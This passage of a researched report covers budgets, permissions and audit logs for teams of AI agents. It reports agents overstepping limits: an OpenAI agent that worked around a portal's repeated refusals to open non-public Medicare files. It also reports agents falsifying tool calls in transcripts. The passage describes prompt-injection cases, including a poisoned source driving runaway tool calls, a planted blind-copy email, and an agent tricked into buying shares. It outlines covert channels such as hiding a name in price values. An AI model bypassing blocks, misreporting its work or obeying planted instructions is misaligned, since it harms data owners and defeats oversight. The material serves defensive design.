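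Some evidence suggests that training on task completion alone makes grants broader. *From Procedures to Permissions* compares versions of one model on the same benchmark. Training on examples of agents working together raised its task completion from 45.0% to 48.1% but lowered its file precision from 35.4% to 22.4%. Training on written procedures made the model's grants more precise and raised completion to 56.6%. Narrower grants therefore don't have to reduce task completion, at least for a model that starts with very broad ones.

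### Why people say yes

A person could refuse excessive requests, but a refusal interrupts the work immediately, while most approvals do no harm. If it takes 30 seconds to read a request properly, a session with 100 requests takes 50 minutes to review.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of its plans. This suggests that people pay more attention to one substantial decision than to dozens of small ones.

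In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. The decline over a session fits fatigue, but other researchers still treat that explanation as unproven. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that most of the developers it studied, all users of coding agents, considered supervision demanding, but it only hypothesizes that they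 review less closely as requests accumulate.

Many people turn off permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules almost as broad. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), "always allow" reduces fatigue but silently widens what the agent may do.

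*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and attributes 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so even a careful user might have approved it.

Users may also grant broad permission deliberately. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. This is a reasonable way to supervise one agent, but it is much harder when three sub-agents work at once or the session runs overnight.

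*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. In that case, a system that set future permissions from past approvals would keep granting access that people had approved only because they were tired or rushed.

### Budgets that always rise

Budgets are also weaker when a company is reluctant to stop unfinished work. Suppose the market report is worth $8 to the company. The session has spent its $5 budget and needs another $4. The company would have refused to pay $9 at the start, but it can't recover the $5, and $4 is a good price for a report worth $8. If the session later needs another $4, the same reasoning applies and the total reaches $13. Each increase looks sensible at the time, but the company loses $5 on the report.

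The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. He studied state-owned firms in socialist economies and argued that managers who expected the state to cover their losses had little reason to control costs. The same problem can arise in a model that has no such expectation. If developers train it in sessions where the budget always rises on request, saving tokens never improves its score.

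Some companies handle their employees' AI budgets similarly. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* describes PMG, an advertising agency that limits each person to $50 a day. Employees who reach the limit more than once may get a larger budget or advice on using other models. At Brainlabs, another agency, a department head reviews the work and raises the limit if it is good. Apple, by contrast, is reportedly imposing a hard cap of $200 a day on its engineers.

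A budget that can rise is still useful if the increase depends on something other than the request. Brainlabs looks at results, and a company could do the same by requiring a finished price table before it releases more money. It could also set a maximum in advance. If the maximum is $8, a session that starts with $5 can receive at most $3 more, however close to completion it appears.

### Who reports the tokens

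An agent under a limit would gain from reporting less than it used. If the writer agent has spent 14,000 of its 15,000 tokens but reports 9,000, it appears to have 6,000 left instead of 1,000. The company can prevent this by taking the count from its gateway instead of from the agent. But the gateway usually relies on the provider's count, and a provider that charges by the token gains from reporting more than the agent used.

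Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, show how a provider could exploit this without changing the answer, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A model might generate "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", and the provider could report four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus".

provider's profit = price per token × tokens reported − cost of generating the answer

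A provider's cost depends on the tokens the model generated, so billing for tokens it didn't generate adds to the provider's profit, minus any cost of disguising them.

One defence is to make providers disclose how likely the model was to produce each token, so that customers can challenge implausible splits. A dishonest provider can still overcharge without finding the longest plausible split, which is computationally very hard. Artola Velasco and colleagues wrote a simple program that splits a few tokens, reports the result if it looks plausible and reports the true tokens if it doesn't. With one small Llama model, it inflated the count by up to 11.2% when the model could choose from a wide range of tokens and by 0.28% when the range was narrower. In both cases, the model's output was set to be more random than usual. The results show that overcharging is possible and could be profitable,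 but they aren't evidence that any provider does it.

Charging by the character would remove the motive:

price = characters in the answer × price per character

Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, if the price of an answer is the sum of its tokens' prices, this motive disappears only when the price depends on the characters alone. To keep its average profit margin, a provider can set its price per character by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At $11 per million tokens and four characters per token, the price would be $2.75 per million characters. A 6,000-character report would cost 1.65 cents however the provider split it into tokens, and the company could check the character count itself.

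This remedy covers only text that the customer receives. Providers of reasoning models also charge for hidden reasoning, and nobody outside the provider can count its characters. The remedy also would not stop a provider from secretly using a cheaper model or favouring longer answers.

### Running up someone else's bill

An attacker can harm the company just by making its agents do more work. In September 2026, SC Media reported a simulation by the security vendor Forcepoint in which a research agent consulted a poisoned source. Each lookup returned more "related topics", which the agent followed as its instructions required.

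An agent with no limits on calls or depth made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. Another agent had a call budget, a limit on how deep its research could branch, and a circuit breaker that stopped the run when tasks multiplied too quickly. It made one call, which cost two cents.

The 500-fold difference is a poor guide to real losses, because Forcepoint set the price of each call and stopped the unprotected agent after 500 calls. It used a simulated lookup instead of a live website and said it had not seen this attack in practice. The simulation shows that an agent can run up costs while following its instructions, without any stolen password or forbidden action. A limit on tool calls wouldn't stop every version of the attack. Forcepoint also describes prompts that tell a model to question its own reasoning from every angle, which can use many tokens without any tool calls.

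A hard $5 limit caps the company's loss, but it also lets the attacker prevent the report if the researcher spends the whole $5 on fake topics. This is another reason to set money aside for the analyst and the writer.

The attack would cost the company more if the budget rose on request, because the researcher could truthfully report that it had found 40 more topics and needed another $5. Whoever approves these requests should therefore see where the topics came from, since 40 leads from one unfamiliar website are a reason to stop the research.

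## Dividing limits among agents that work together

How much money to set aside for the analyst and the writer depends on how much another dollar would improve each agent's part of the report. The orchestrator also has to divide permissions, and permissions that are safe for each agent separately can be unsafe for the session as a whole.

### Spending until the gains are equal

Equal and proportional splits ignore how quickly each part of the work stops improving. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, estimate this for every phase of a task and calculate the division from it. A language model, the controller, first estimates how many tokens each phase needs to reach about 50% and about 90% of its potential quality, and how much the phase can contribute at most. Ordinary software converts the tokens to dollars and fits a curve:

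quality from a phase = a × (1 − e^(−bx))

Here x is the money the phase receives, a is the most it can contribute, and b sets how quickly it approaches that maximum.

Suppose the market report has only two phases, research and writing, and $5 to spend. Research can contribute 60 of 100 quality points, and gets halfway there at $1.39 and 90% of the way at $4.61. Writing can contribute 40 points, and reaches the same marks at 46 cents and $1.54. The curves are then

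research = 60 × (1 − e^(−0.5x))
writing = 40 × (1 − e^(−1.5y))

and their slopes, 30e^(−0.5x) and 60e^(−1.5y), give the points each phase gains per extra dollar:

| Research | Writing | Research gains per dollar | Writing gains per dollar | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $2.50 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 81.9 |
| $3.40 | $1.60 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 85.4 |
| $4.00 | $1.00 | 4.1 | 13.4 | 83.0 |

Moving money to the phase that gains more from an extra dollar raises the total, so the best division is where both phases gain the same from an extra dollar, at about $3.40 and $1.60. ZEBRA finds this division by setting a trial rate of gain and giving each phase money until its gain per extra dollar falls to that rate. It then raises the rate if the phases use more than $5 in total, or lowers it if money is left over.

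With a very small budget, this method can leave a phase with nothing. The first dollar spent on writing is worth twice as much as the first spent on research, so a budget below 46 cents would all go to writing, and the report would contain no research. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen also test a version that multiplies the phases' qualities instead of adding them, with each quality equal to 1 − ae^(−bx). If a is 1 for research, spending nothing on research makes the product zero, so the software has to fund it.

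### How much the calculation helps

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested ZEBRA on 150 programming problems with four phases: planning, breaking the problem down, writing code and refining it. They set budgets at 50% and 80% of what each problem cost without a limit, and ran each method 15 times per problem. The table gives the share of the unlimited score that each method kept:

| Who divided the budget | 50% budget | 80% budget |
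|---|---|---|
| A language model, directly | 88.1% | 94.3% |
| ZEBRA, adding qualities | 92.0% | 98.1% |
| ZEBRA, multiplying qualities | 94.4% | 97.5% |

The advantage came from the medium and hard problems. The language model allocated about half the budget to refinement regardless of difficulty. At the 50% budget, ZEBRA allocated 30–45% to refinement on easy problems and 60–66% on harder ones.

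A much simpler method divides the money in proportion to what each phase cost in earlier, unlimited runs. It kept about 92.6% of the score at the 50% budget, which tied with the adding version of ZEBRA, and the multiplying version beat it only narrowly (p = 0.049). A company that produces a market report every week already has these cost figures, so it would gain little from the curves, which are more useful for a new kind of task.

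Equal division scored lower on the programming problems with an 80% budget than ZEBRA did with a 50% budget. But it tied with ZEBRA on a set of questions that agents answered in three phases of about equal importance. The language model kept only 82.9% of the score on those questions because it gave two-thirds of the money to the first phase.

These results leave the controller's own cost out of the budget. At the 50% budget, that cost added about another third. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen paid it from the same budget, ZEBRA was still ahead at 80%, but at 50% its lead on the question-answering task was no longer significant. The controller's fee of less than a cent mattered because each problem cost only a cent or two. The same fee would hardly matter in a $5 session.

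A bigger limitation is that ZEBRA requires the phases to be known beforehand. If the orchestrator finds a gap and starts another researcher, that researcher has no curve. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tried redividing the money partway through, but it didn't improve the results.

### Who should make the division

In one variant, Hamri and Talgam-Cohen gave a language model the fitted curves and let it choose the split. Scores were more than 4 points lower than with the solver, so it seems better to use the model for estimates and ordinary software for the arithmetic.

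Dividing the work is harder to reduce to arithmetic. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared three arrangements in a simulated kitchen where agents cook dishes to order. In the first, each agent decided for itself. In the second, a planner wrote a plan whenever an order arrived, finished or expired, and the agents chose their own actions. In the third, one central model chose every action for every agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as planner or central model and Llama 3.1 70B as the workers, the results were:

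| | Orders, 3 agents | Orders per dollar | Orders, 6 agents | Orders per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents decide alone | 22 | 1.8 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Planner | 57 | 6.1 | 77 | 4.8 |
| Central model | 66 | 2.9 | 98 | 3.6 |

Central control completed the most orders, and planning completed the most per dollar. The central arrangement used the expensive model for every action, while the planner left most of the work to a cheaper one, so part of the difference in orders per dollar comes from the models' prices. The models are also old now. Like the planner, the orchestrator in the market-research session hands out tasks and lets the sub-agents choose their own steps.

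The planner was poor at judging each agent's strengths. When Amayuelas and colleagues gave it each model's past success rate, efficiency rose, especially in teams with weak members. An orchestrator that divides a budget probably needs similar figures on past costs. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) proposes having a planner break up the task and a separate component match agents to the parts. A company could then change its agents without retraining the planner.

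### Several agents against one at equal cost

Dividing a budget makes sense only if several agents do better than one agent with the whole amount. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. They matched the average number of reasoning tokens at 4,800 per attempt. The kind of team that resembles the market-research session has an orchestrator and sub-agents:

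| Task | Single agent's success | Change with an orchestrated team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative. In financial analysis, for example, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. In that task, one agent could study company filings while others looked at news and operations. In the game, each step depended on the last, and the team used its tokens to discuss work that one agent could finish in three moves. Across all the teams and tasks, the average change was −0.3%. The market report resembles both financial analysis and web research, so these figures don't show whether it needs a team.

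Kim and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The rule correctly predicted whether adding agents would help or hurt in 15 of 16 further comparisons, though these compared the single agent with whichever of the four teams did best. The statistical term behind the threshold is also not significant under a stricter test that accounts for there being only six sets of tasks.

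The budgets may also not have been equal. The orchestrated team succeeded about as often as the single agent overall, but the paper reports less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens for the team. Both figures can be correct only if the team used more tokens in total, so the matching probably covered only part of the token use.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, enforced a limit much more strictly. They simulated about 7,950 customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They compared a single agent with a team made up of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser, all running the same model. The team shared one ledger, which reserved tokens before each call. The team's limit was four times what the single agent used in a fairly long conversation (the 75th percentile).

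Even with that allowance, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. Across all 13, the single agent succeeded in 70% of conversations and the team in 39%. Conversations in which the team ran out of tokens accounted for 74% of the loss. But the limit wasn't the only problem. When Yang and Shi removed it for three combinations, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

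The team had a serious design fault. Its orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and only a quarter of its orders to change a record were carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi then showed the orchestrator the descriptions without letting it use the tools. In a small trial, this raised the share to 13 of 18, but they didn't repeat the main experiment with this change. Its result is therefore strong evidence against this particular team and weaker evidence against teams in general. The fault also suggests that an orchestrator without permission to use a tool may still need to know how the tool works.

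Tran and Kiela (2026) found in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that one agent matched or beat several on questions that require combining facts, when both used the same number of thinking tokens. They argue that a message between agents can lose information from the original text but cannot add any. On that argument, a team can catch up when a single agent uses its long context badly or the team uses more tokens. *AgentBalance* (2025), by contrast, reports that single models often did worse than its multi-agent design at set token budgets.

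More agents also leave less for each step. Kim and colleagues fit a curve to the number of reasoning turns:

turns = 2.72 × (agents + 0.5)^1.724

Going from three agents to six raises the number of turns from about 24 to 69. With 4,800 tokens in total, the average turn shrinks from about 200 tokens to 70. These numbers are rough because the curve comes from a few averages. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents on app-development tasks. But total tokens, which the company pays for, kept rising with more agents.

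On cost alone, one agent is a sensible default for the market report unless the research splits cleanly into parts. But a single agent would need access to the web, the customer folder and email at once. The company may reasonably pay more for a team to keep those permissions separate.

### When early agents leave too little

Starvation occurs when the agents that work first leave too little for those that follow. In the two-phase example, suppose the researcher keeps finding useful pages and spends $4.50. Research quality rises from 49.0 points to 53.7, but the writer has only 50 cents left, so its contribution falls from 36.4 points to 21.1 and the total drops from 85.4 to 74.8.

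The simplest remedy is a floor, an amount that only the writer may use. It doesn't have to be exact. With a floor of $1, the researcher can spend at most $4, and the report still scores 83.0. If the writer needs only 60 cents, the other 40 cents go unused. The software can reduce that waste by releasing part of the floor once the writer has a complete draft, but by then the researcher may have stopped.

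Another remedy is to warn the agents when money runs low. This costs almost nothing, but its effectiveness depends on timing. Yang and Shi's software prompted the agents to wrap up when the remaining money fell to about 4% of the limit or the cost of two typical calls, whichever was larger. Many conversations still ran out of money. An earlier warning would have left more time to finish, but would also have cut short conversations that could have used the remaining money.

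The orchestrator could also have the writer draft an outline first, then give the researcher only the questions that the outline raises. This directs the research at what the report needs, but it uses part of the budget on an outline that the research may overturn.

### When agents wait for one another

Reservations can cause the opposite problem, in which money is available but no agent can use it. Suppose $1 is left. The researcher and the analyst each need to reserve 40 cents and then another 30, and each keeps its reservations until it finishes. After both reserve 40 cents, only 20 cents remain, so they deadlock, each waiting indefinitely for the other to release money.

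The money would have been enough if the agents had taken turns. Suppose each job really costs 30 cents. The researcher reserves 70 cents, spends 30 and returns 40, which leaves exactly the 70 cents that the analyst needs. There are several standard ways to prevent or break a deadlock:

- **Reserve everything at once.** An agent gets the full 70 cents or nothing, so it never holds part of what it needs. The agents then do less work in parallel, and each has to know its total need before it starts.
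- **Check that someone can finish.** Before granting a reservation, the software confirms that the agents could still finish in some order. Here it would make the analyst wait before reserving its first 40 cents. This is the banker's algorithm, which Edsger Dijkstra devised in the 1960s. It needs a maximum for every agent, and agents that overstate theirs will wait for no reason.
- **Set a time limit.** An agent that waits too long gives up its reservation and starts again. This needs no forecasts, but the session may pay twice for the same work, and the software cannot safely release money for a call that may already have run.
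- **Refuse instead of waiting.** Khan's locked pool did this. Nobody gets stuck, but an agent may abandon work that the session could have afforded a minute later.

A floor for the writer can itself block the session. The writer cannot start until the analyst finishes, and the analyst may be 10 cents short while the writer's dollar goes unused. The company therefore needs a rule for releasing part of the floor, such as letting the orchestrator give up to 20 cents of it to an agent whose result the writer is waiting for.

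### Permissions that are safe apart

A session stays within its budget if the agents' shares add up to no more than the total and each agent stays within its share. The same isn't true of permissions, because agents can pass information to each other. For example, an analyst agent may be able to open the customer folder but not send email, while a writer agent can send email but not open the folder. If the analyst passes customers' names to the writer, the two can leak the list while each stays within its own permissions.

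Surapani and colleagues explain this with two graphs. The delegation graph shows who gave authority to whom, and the information graph shows where each piece of content came from and where it can go. A capability token checks the delegation graph, but the leak happens in the information graph, so an enforcement point has to consult both before it allows an action.

The second graph for the market-research session has two exits, search queries and email. If every agent reports to the orchestrator and receives instructions from it, the contents of the customer folder can reach both. The company can close the route to search queries by withholding the analyst's findings from the researcher. The writer needs those findings for the report, so the company cannot close the route to email in the same way.

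### Rules for the whole session

The bluntest rule bans a combination of permissions outright. For example, no session may have access to both the customer folder and external email. This rule is easy to check before work starts, but it also blocks sessions that would never use both permissions. In Noyan's test, nearly all the legitimate tasks that such rules blocked would never have used the banned combination.

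A less strict rule allows email until an agent opens the folder. Under this rule, a session could email the client a question and read the folder later, but the market report requires reading the folder before sending email.

Information-flow rules follow the data itself. The software attaches labels to everything an agent reads, and applies two conditions:

labels on an output = all the labels on everything the agent has read
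an output may leave only if its recipient may receive every label on it

The first condition has to be this broad because nobody can tell from outside which parts of its context a model used. As a result, labels spread quickly:

1. The analyst reads the folder, so its price table carries the label "customer data".
2. The orchestrator reads the table, so everything it writes afterwards carries the label too.
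3. The orchestrator asks the researcher to look up one more competitor. The request contains only the competitor's name, but it carries the label.
4. The researcher's search query inherits the label, and the software refuses to send it to the search engine.

The company could finish all the web research before the analyst opens the folder, but then the analyst's findings couldn't prompt another search. Or the analyst could send its table straight to the writer, but the orchestrator would have to plan without knowing what the table contains.

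Neither change gets the report itself past the rule, so the company still needs a person's approval or trusted software that clears the findings for release. The software could reject everything except a table in a fixed form, such as ten prices between $0.00 and $999.99. That stops accidental leaks, but an analyst following a planted instruction could still hide a message in the numbers. Each price can take 100,000 values, or about 16.6 bits, so ten prices can carry about 20 characters, enough for a customer's name. A program that calculates average prices directly from the files would prevent the model from choosing the numbers. But someone has to write that program for each kind of report, and an average over one customer would still reveal that customer's price.

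All these rules depend on the software having a complete list of the routes between the agents. A company that relies on separation should therefore test whether the agents can communicate, including through routes not intended for messages, such as a shared folder. Even a shared budget can be a route, because one agent can signal to another by varying how much it uses.

Checking for leaks also uses tokens, and the agent that uses its tokens on the check may not be the one that benefits. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that researchers usually study token budgets and security separately, and that agents with separate budgets will tend to use too few tokens on defences that protect the others. If the analyst uses 3,000 tokens to remove names from its findings, it has 3,000 fewer for the price table, but the removal protects the whole session. The company can avoid this conflict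 by setting aside tokens for the check before dividing the rest of the session's budget among the agents.

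## What an audit record must show

Suppose the client receives the market report, finds another customer's price in it and complains the next day. The agents have stopped by then, so the company has to work out what happened from its records. Each question an auditor would ask requires particular fields. For the email in dispute, they might contain:

| Question | Field | Record of the email |
|---|---|---|
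| Which piece of work was this? | Session identifier | MR-118 |
| Who authorised it? | Principal | The company, through its sales manager |
| Through which agents? | Agent and parent agent | The writer, started by the orchestrator |
| Under what limits? | Permission and constraints | Email to the client's address only, with any subject and text |
| At what cost? | Reservation and settled cost | One email reserved, one used |
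| Was it allowed or refused, and why? | Decision and policy version | Allowed under policy version 6, because the manager had approved a draft |
| What changed outside the system? | External effect | Email sent at 10:38, with the provider's receipt |

Surapani and colleagues would also record each tool call's inputs and outputs, with sensitive parts removed, and which information led to which action. They want the log to preserve the delegation chain as it stood at the time of the call. The policy version at that time also matters, because the company may have changed its rules before anyone complains.

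### Reconstructing the disputed email

The sales manager insists that she approved a report without any customer's price in it. The writer's closing message states that it sent the approved report. The log contains five earlier records from the same session:

| Time | Who acted | Request | Decision | Reserved / settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12 | Analyst | Read two customer files | Allowed | None |
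| 10:31 | Writer | Model call that produced draft A | Allowed | 15 cents / 9 cents |
| 10:34 | Sales manager | Approve draft A | Recorded | None |
| 10:36 | Writer | Model call that produced draft B | Allowed | 15 cents / 6 cents |
| 10:37 | Writer | Email draft B to the client, with a blind copy to a stranger | Refused, because the token doesn't list a "bcc" field | None |

The log identifies each draft by its hash. The company hashes the text the client received and finds that it matches draft B, so the writer changed the report after the manager approved it. Policy version 6 required an approval in the session but didn't require the email to match the approved text. The writer had permission to email that address, so the enforcement point let the new text through. The company can fix this by allowing an email only if the hash of its text matches the hash of the approved draft.

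The price probably came from the customer files, since the log lists them among the inputs to the analyst's table, and the table among the inputs to draft B. The two drafts cost 15 cents together, and the email used up the session's limit of one.

The refused request at 10:37 suggests a more serious problem. The writer had no legitimate reason to copy in a stranger, so it may have followed a planted instruction. The company should examine the pages the researcher opened. If the log contained only successful actions, nobody would know to check those pages.

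### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed delegation chain | Which key passed which permission to which other key | Whether anyone used the permission |
| Ledger | How much the session reserved and was charged | What the money was for |
| Record of a refusal | That the software stopped one request | Whether the agent found another way |
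| Email provider's receipt | That the provider accepted the email | Who authorised it |
| Agent's own account | What the agent reported | Whether the report is true |

The delegation chain doesn't show whether the writer sent any email. In Niyikiza's draft, a derived token identifies its signer by a fingerprint of the signing key, so the company also needs a separate record of which agent held which key.

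Surapani and colleagues distinguish between proving that the holder of a key signed something, which signatures do reliably, and proving that a person intended the result. Signatures can't prove intent here because a language model chose the steps between the manager's request for a market report and the email. Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography won't solve this. The company has to ask a person before consequential actions, or prove formally that an action falls within the original instruction.

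The ledger has a similar limit, because a charge doesn't show what the agent did. A 6-cent charge at 10:36 could equally be for correcting a spelling mistake or adding a customer's price. The amount also depends on the provider's token count, which may be wrong.

Zhang points out that a denied request shows only that the runtime denied that action; the agent may still have had another way to achieve the same effect. Zhang's runtime also never accepts a record as a permission, so an agent cannot use the log entry for yesterday's approval to send another email today.

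An agent's own account of what it did is the weakest evidence. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news, and the research agent hid an instruction in its reply. The assistant followed the instruction and bought ten shares, but the user saw only the news summary.

Even a full transcript may be unreliable if agents can alter it. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), the research organisation METR found falsified tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from one incident, though on a small scale. The enforcement point should therefore write the log, and the agents should have no permission to change it.

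### Making alterations visible

Someone who takes over an agent has an obvious reason to delete its refused requests. A hash chain makes such changes detectable, because each new hash covers both the latest record and the previous hash:

h_n = H(h_(n−1), record_n)

If someone edits the refusal at 10:37, its hash no longer matches, and neither do any of the later hashes. But a person who controls the whole log could recompute them all. To prevent this, the company has to regularly deposit the latest hash with another organisation or in a public log.

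If the company deposits a hash at 10:00 and another at 11:00, someone could rewrite the 10:37 record at 10:50 without leaving a mismatch. Depositing a hash before and after every email would protect the most important records much sooner, and would add only two deposits to a session that sends one email.

Zhang's runtime doesn't have this protection. Zhang acknowledges that the runtime's local records are not cryptographically tamper-proof and that an administrator with direct database access can alter them.

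A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Comparing the audit record with independent sources can reveal some omissions. Settled costs across all sessions should add up to the model provider's bill, and every receipt from the email provider should match an allowed request in the record. Neither comparison would reveal a missing record of a file read, because reading a file costs nothing and produces no receipt.

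### When a sub-agent works on another organisation's system

If an outside firm runs the analyst, the company's log shows only the question the orchestrator sent and the table that came back, so the firm's log has to show which files the analyst read and what it spent. Surapani and colleagues describe several obstacles to combining such logs. The two organisations may use different formats, an agent in the middle may drop or shorten the original task, and one organisation may delete its records before the other needs them.

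Their clocks may disagree too. If the analyst finishes its table at 10:20 but the firm's clock is 30 minutes fast, the table will appear to date from 10:50, after the email that quotes it. The company can still establish the order if the writer's record includes the table's hash as an input. PROV-DM, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides a common vocabulary for recording that one item came from another and that one agent acted on behalf of another. An auditor can then follow these links from the email back to the company.

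Credentials may not preserve that history. OAuth token exchange can list the agents that acted earlier, but Niyikiza notes that this list is only informational and doesn't let a verifier check the chain. The company could instead require the firm to attach the session identifier to every record, return a signed list of calls and costs, and keep its logs for an agreed period.

Many organisations probably can't trace their agents this far. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body) and Strata (an identity-software company), in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. Surapani and colleagues consider a call with a valid credential but no traceable origin more dangerous than one with no credential, because it looks legitimate.

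### Full logs and private data

A log that stores every input in full contains a second copy of the customer folder, so anyone who can read the log can read the customers' details without permission to open the folder. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log may also contain the agents' intermediate reasoning and details from their credentials, which makes it a valuable target.

If the log stores hashes in place of text, the company can still check whether a draft matches the log, but someone who steals the log cannot read the draft. Short values such as prices need extra protection, because a thief can guess them by hashing every possibility and comparing the results with the log. An ordinary computer can hash all 100,000 possible prices below $1,000 in less than a second. Combining each value with a secret random number before hashing it prevents such guessing.

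However, a hash is little use to an investigator who no longer has the text. If the company has deleted draft B, the investigator can't tell from the hash whether the draft contained a price. If a web page with a planted instruction has since changed, the investigator can't recover the instruction from the original page's hash.

The company could keep the hashes permanently and put the texts in a separate encrypted store, with fewer readers and a deletion date. It could then delete a customer's details without breaking the hash chain. Surapani and colleagues also suggest keeping full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. That would preserve a harmful email in full, but its cause may be an earlier search that looked harmless and was only summarized.

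### Eighty-three days from breach to notification

Even detailed records don't help until someone examines them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

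| Date in Australia | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

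The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI had used an address meant for security tips from the public.

The breach seems to have done little harm. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had responded. But the vulnerability was still there in September, so an attacker could have used it in the meantime. The government's systems hadn't detected the breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might never have come to light without the company's email.

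Searching old records is also expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. The review covers all of OpenAI's possible incidents of this kind, not only the Medicare breach. It goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

An automatic check during the session might have caught the breach sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Software can watch for a series of refusals followed by access through another route. This check would sometimes flag harmless sessions, but reviewing them would probably take much less work than searching petabytes of data months later.

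Faster detection would have shortened only part of the delay, because OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the incident before telling the government. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that it should notify those affected even with partial information.

According to public accounts, OpenAI's records showed that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. The news reports don't describe the log's fields, any protection against tampering, or the limits on the agent's permissions and spending. Without those details, outsiders can't judge how much weight to give OpenAI's finding of no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The finding is strong if the log captured every request and response, but any missing ones could have involved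 patient records. The Australian investigators may be able to compare OpenAI's records with the portal's own.

### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act has the most specific logging rules of the laws that Surapani and colleagues review. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 12 will require these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 will require providers to keep the logs for at least six months. That minimum would be too short for a review like OpenAI's, which reaches back almost a year. Article 14 will require that people can monitor these systems, intervene and interrupt them.

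The Act requires traceability but doesn't prescribe a format for the records. An agent used in employment or essential services may count as high-risk, but the Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks that don't materially influence a decision. The market-research session would probably fall outside these rules. But if the customer folder contains personal data about people in the EU, the company has duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), including documenting its legal basis for using the data and answering people's requests for their data. Those duties can also apply to the log.

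Other frameworks are less specific. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents calls for traceability and auditability. A cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with. It also notes that companies' existing audit systems were not designed for delegation among several agents. The American health-privacy law HIPAA and the payment-card industry's security standard both require audit records, but Surapani and colleagues observe that both assume a single application or transaction.

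Rules on disclosure are even less settled. In September 2026 OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a requirement.

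Surapani and colleagues identify no rule in any of these texts about budgets that agents pass to one another. Article 12 refers to events in general and doesn't mention reservations or charges, though a provider could include them in its logs. A company that wants to know how its three agents spent $5 will have to record that on its own initiative.
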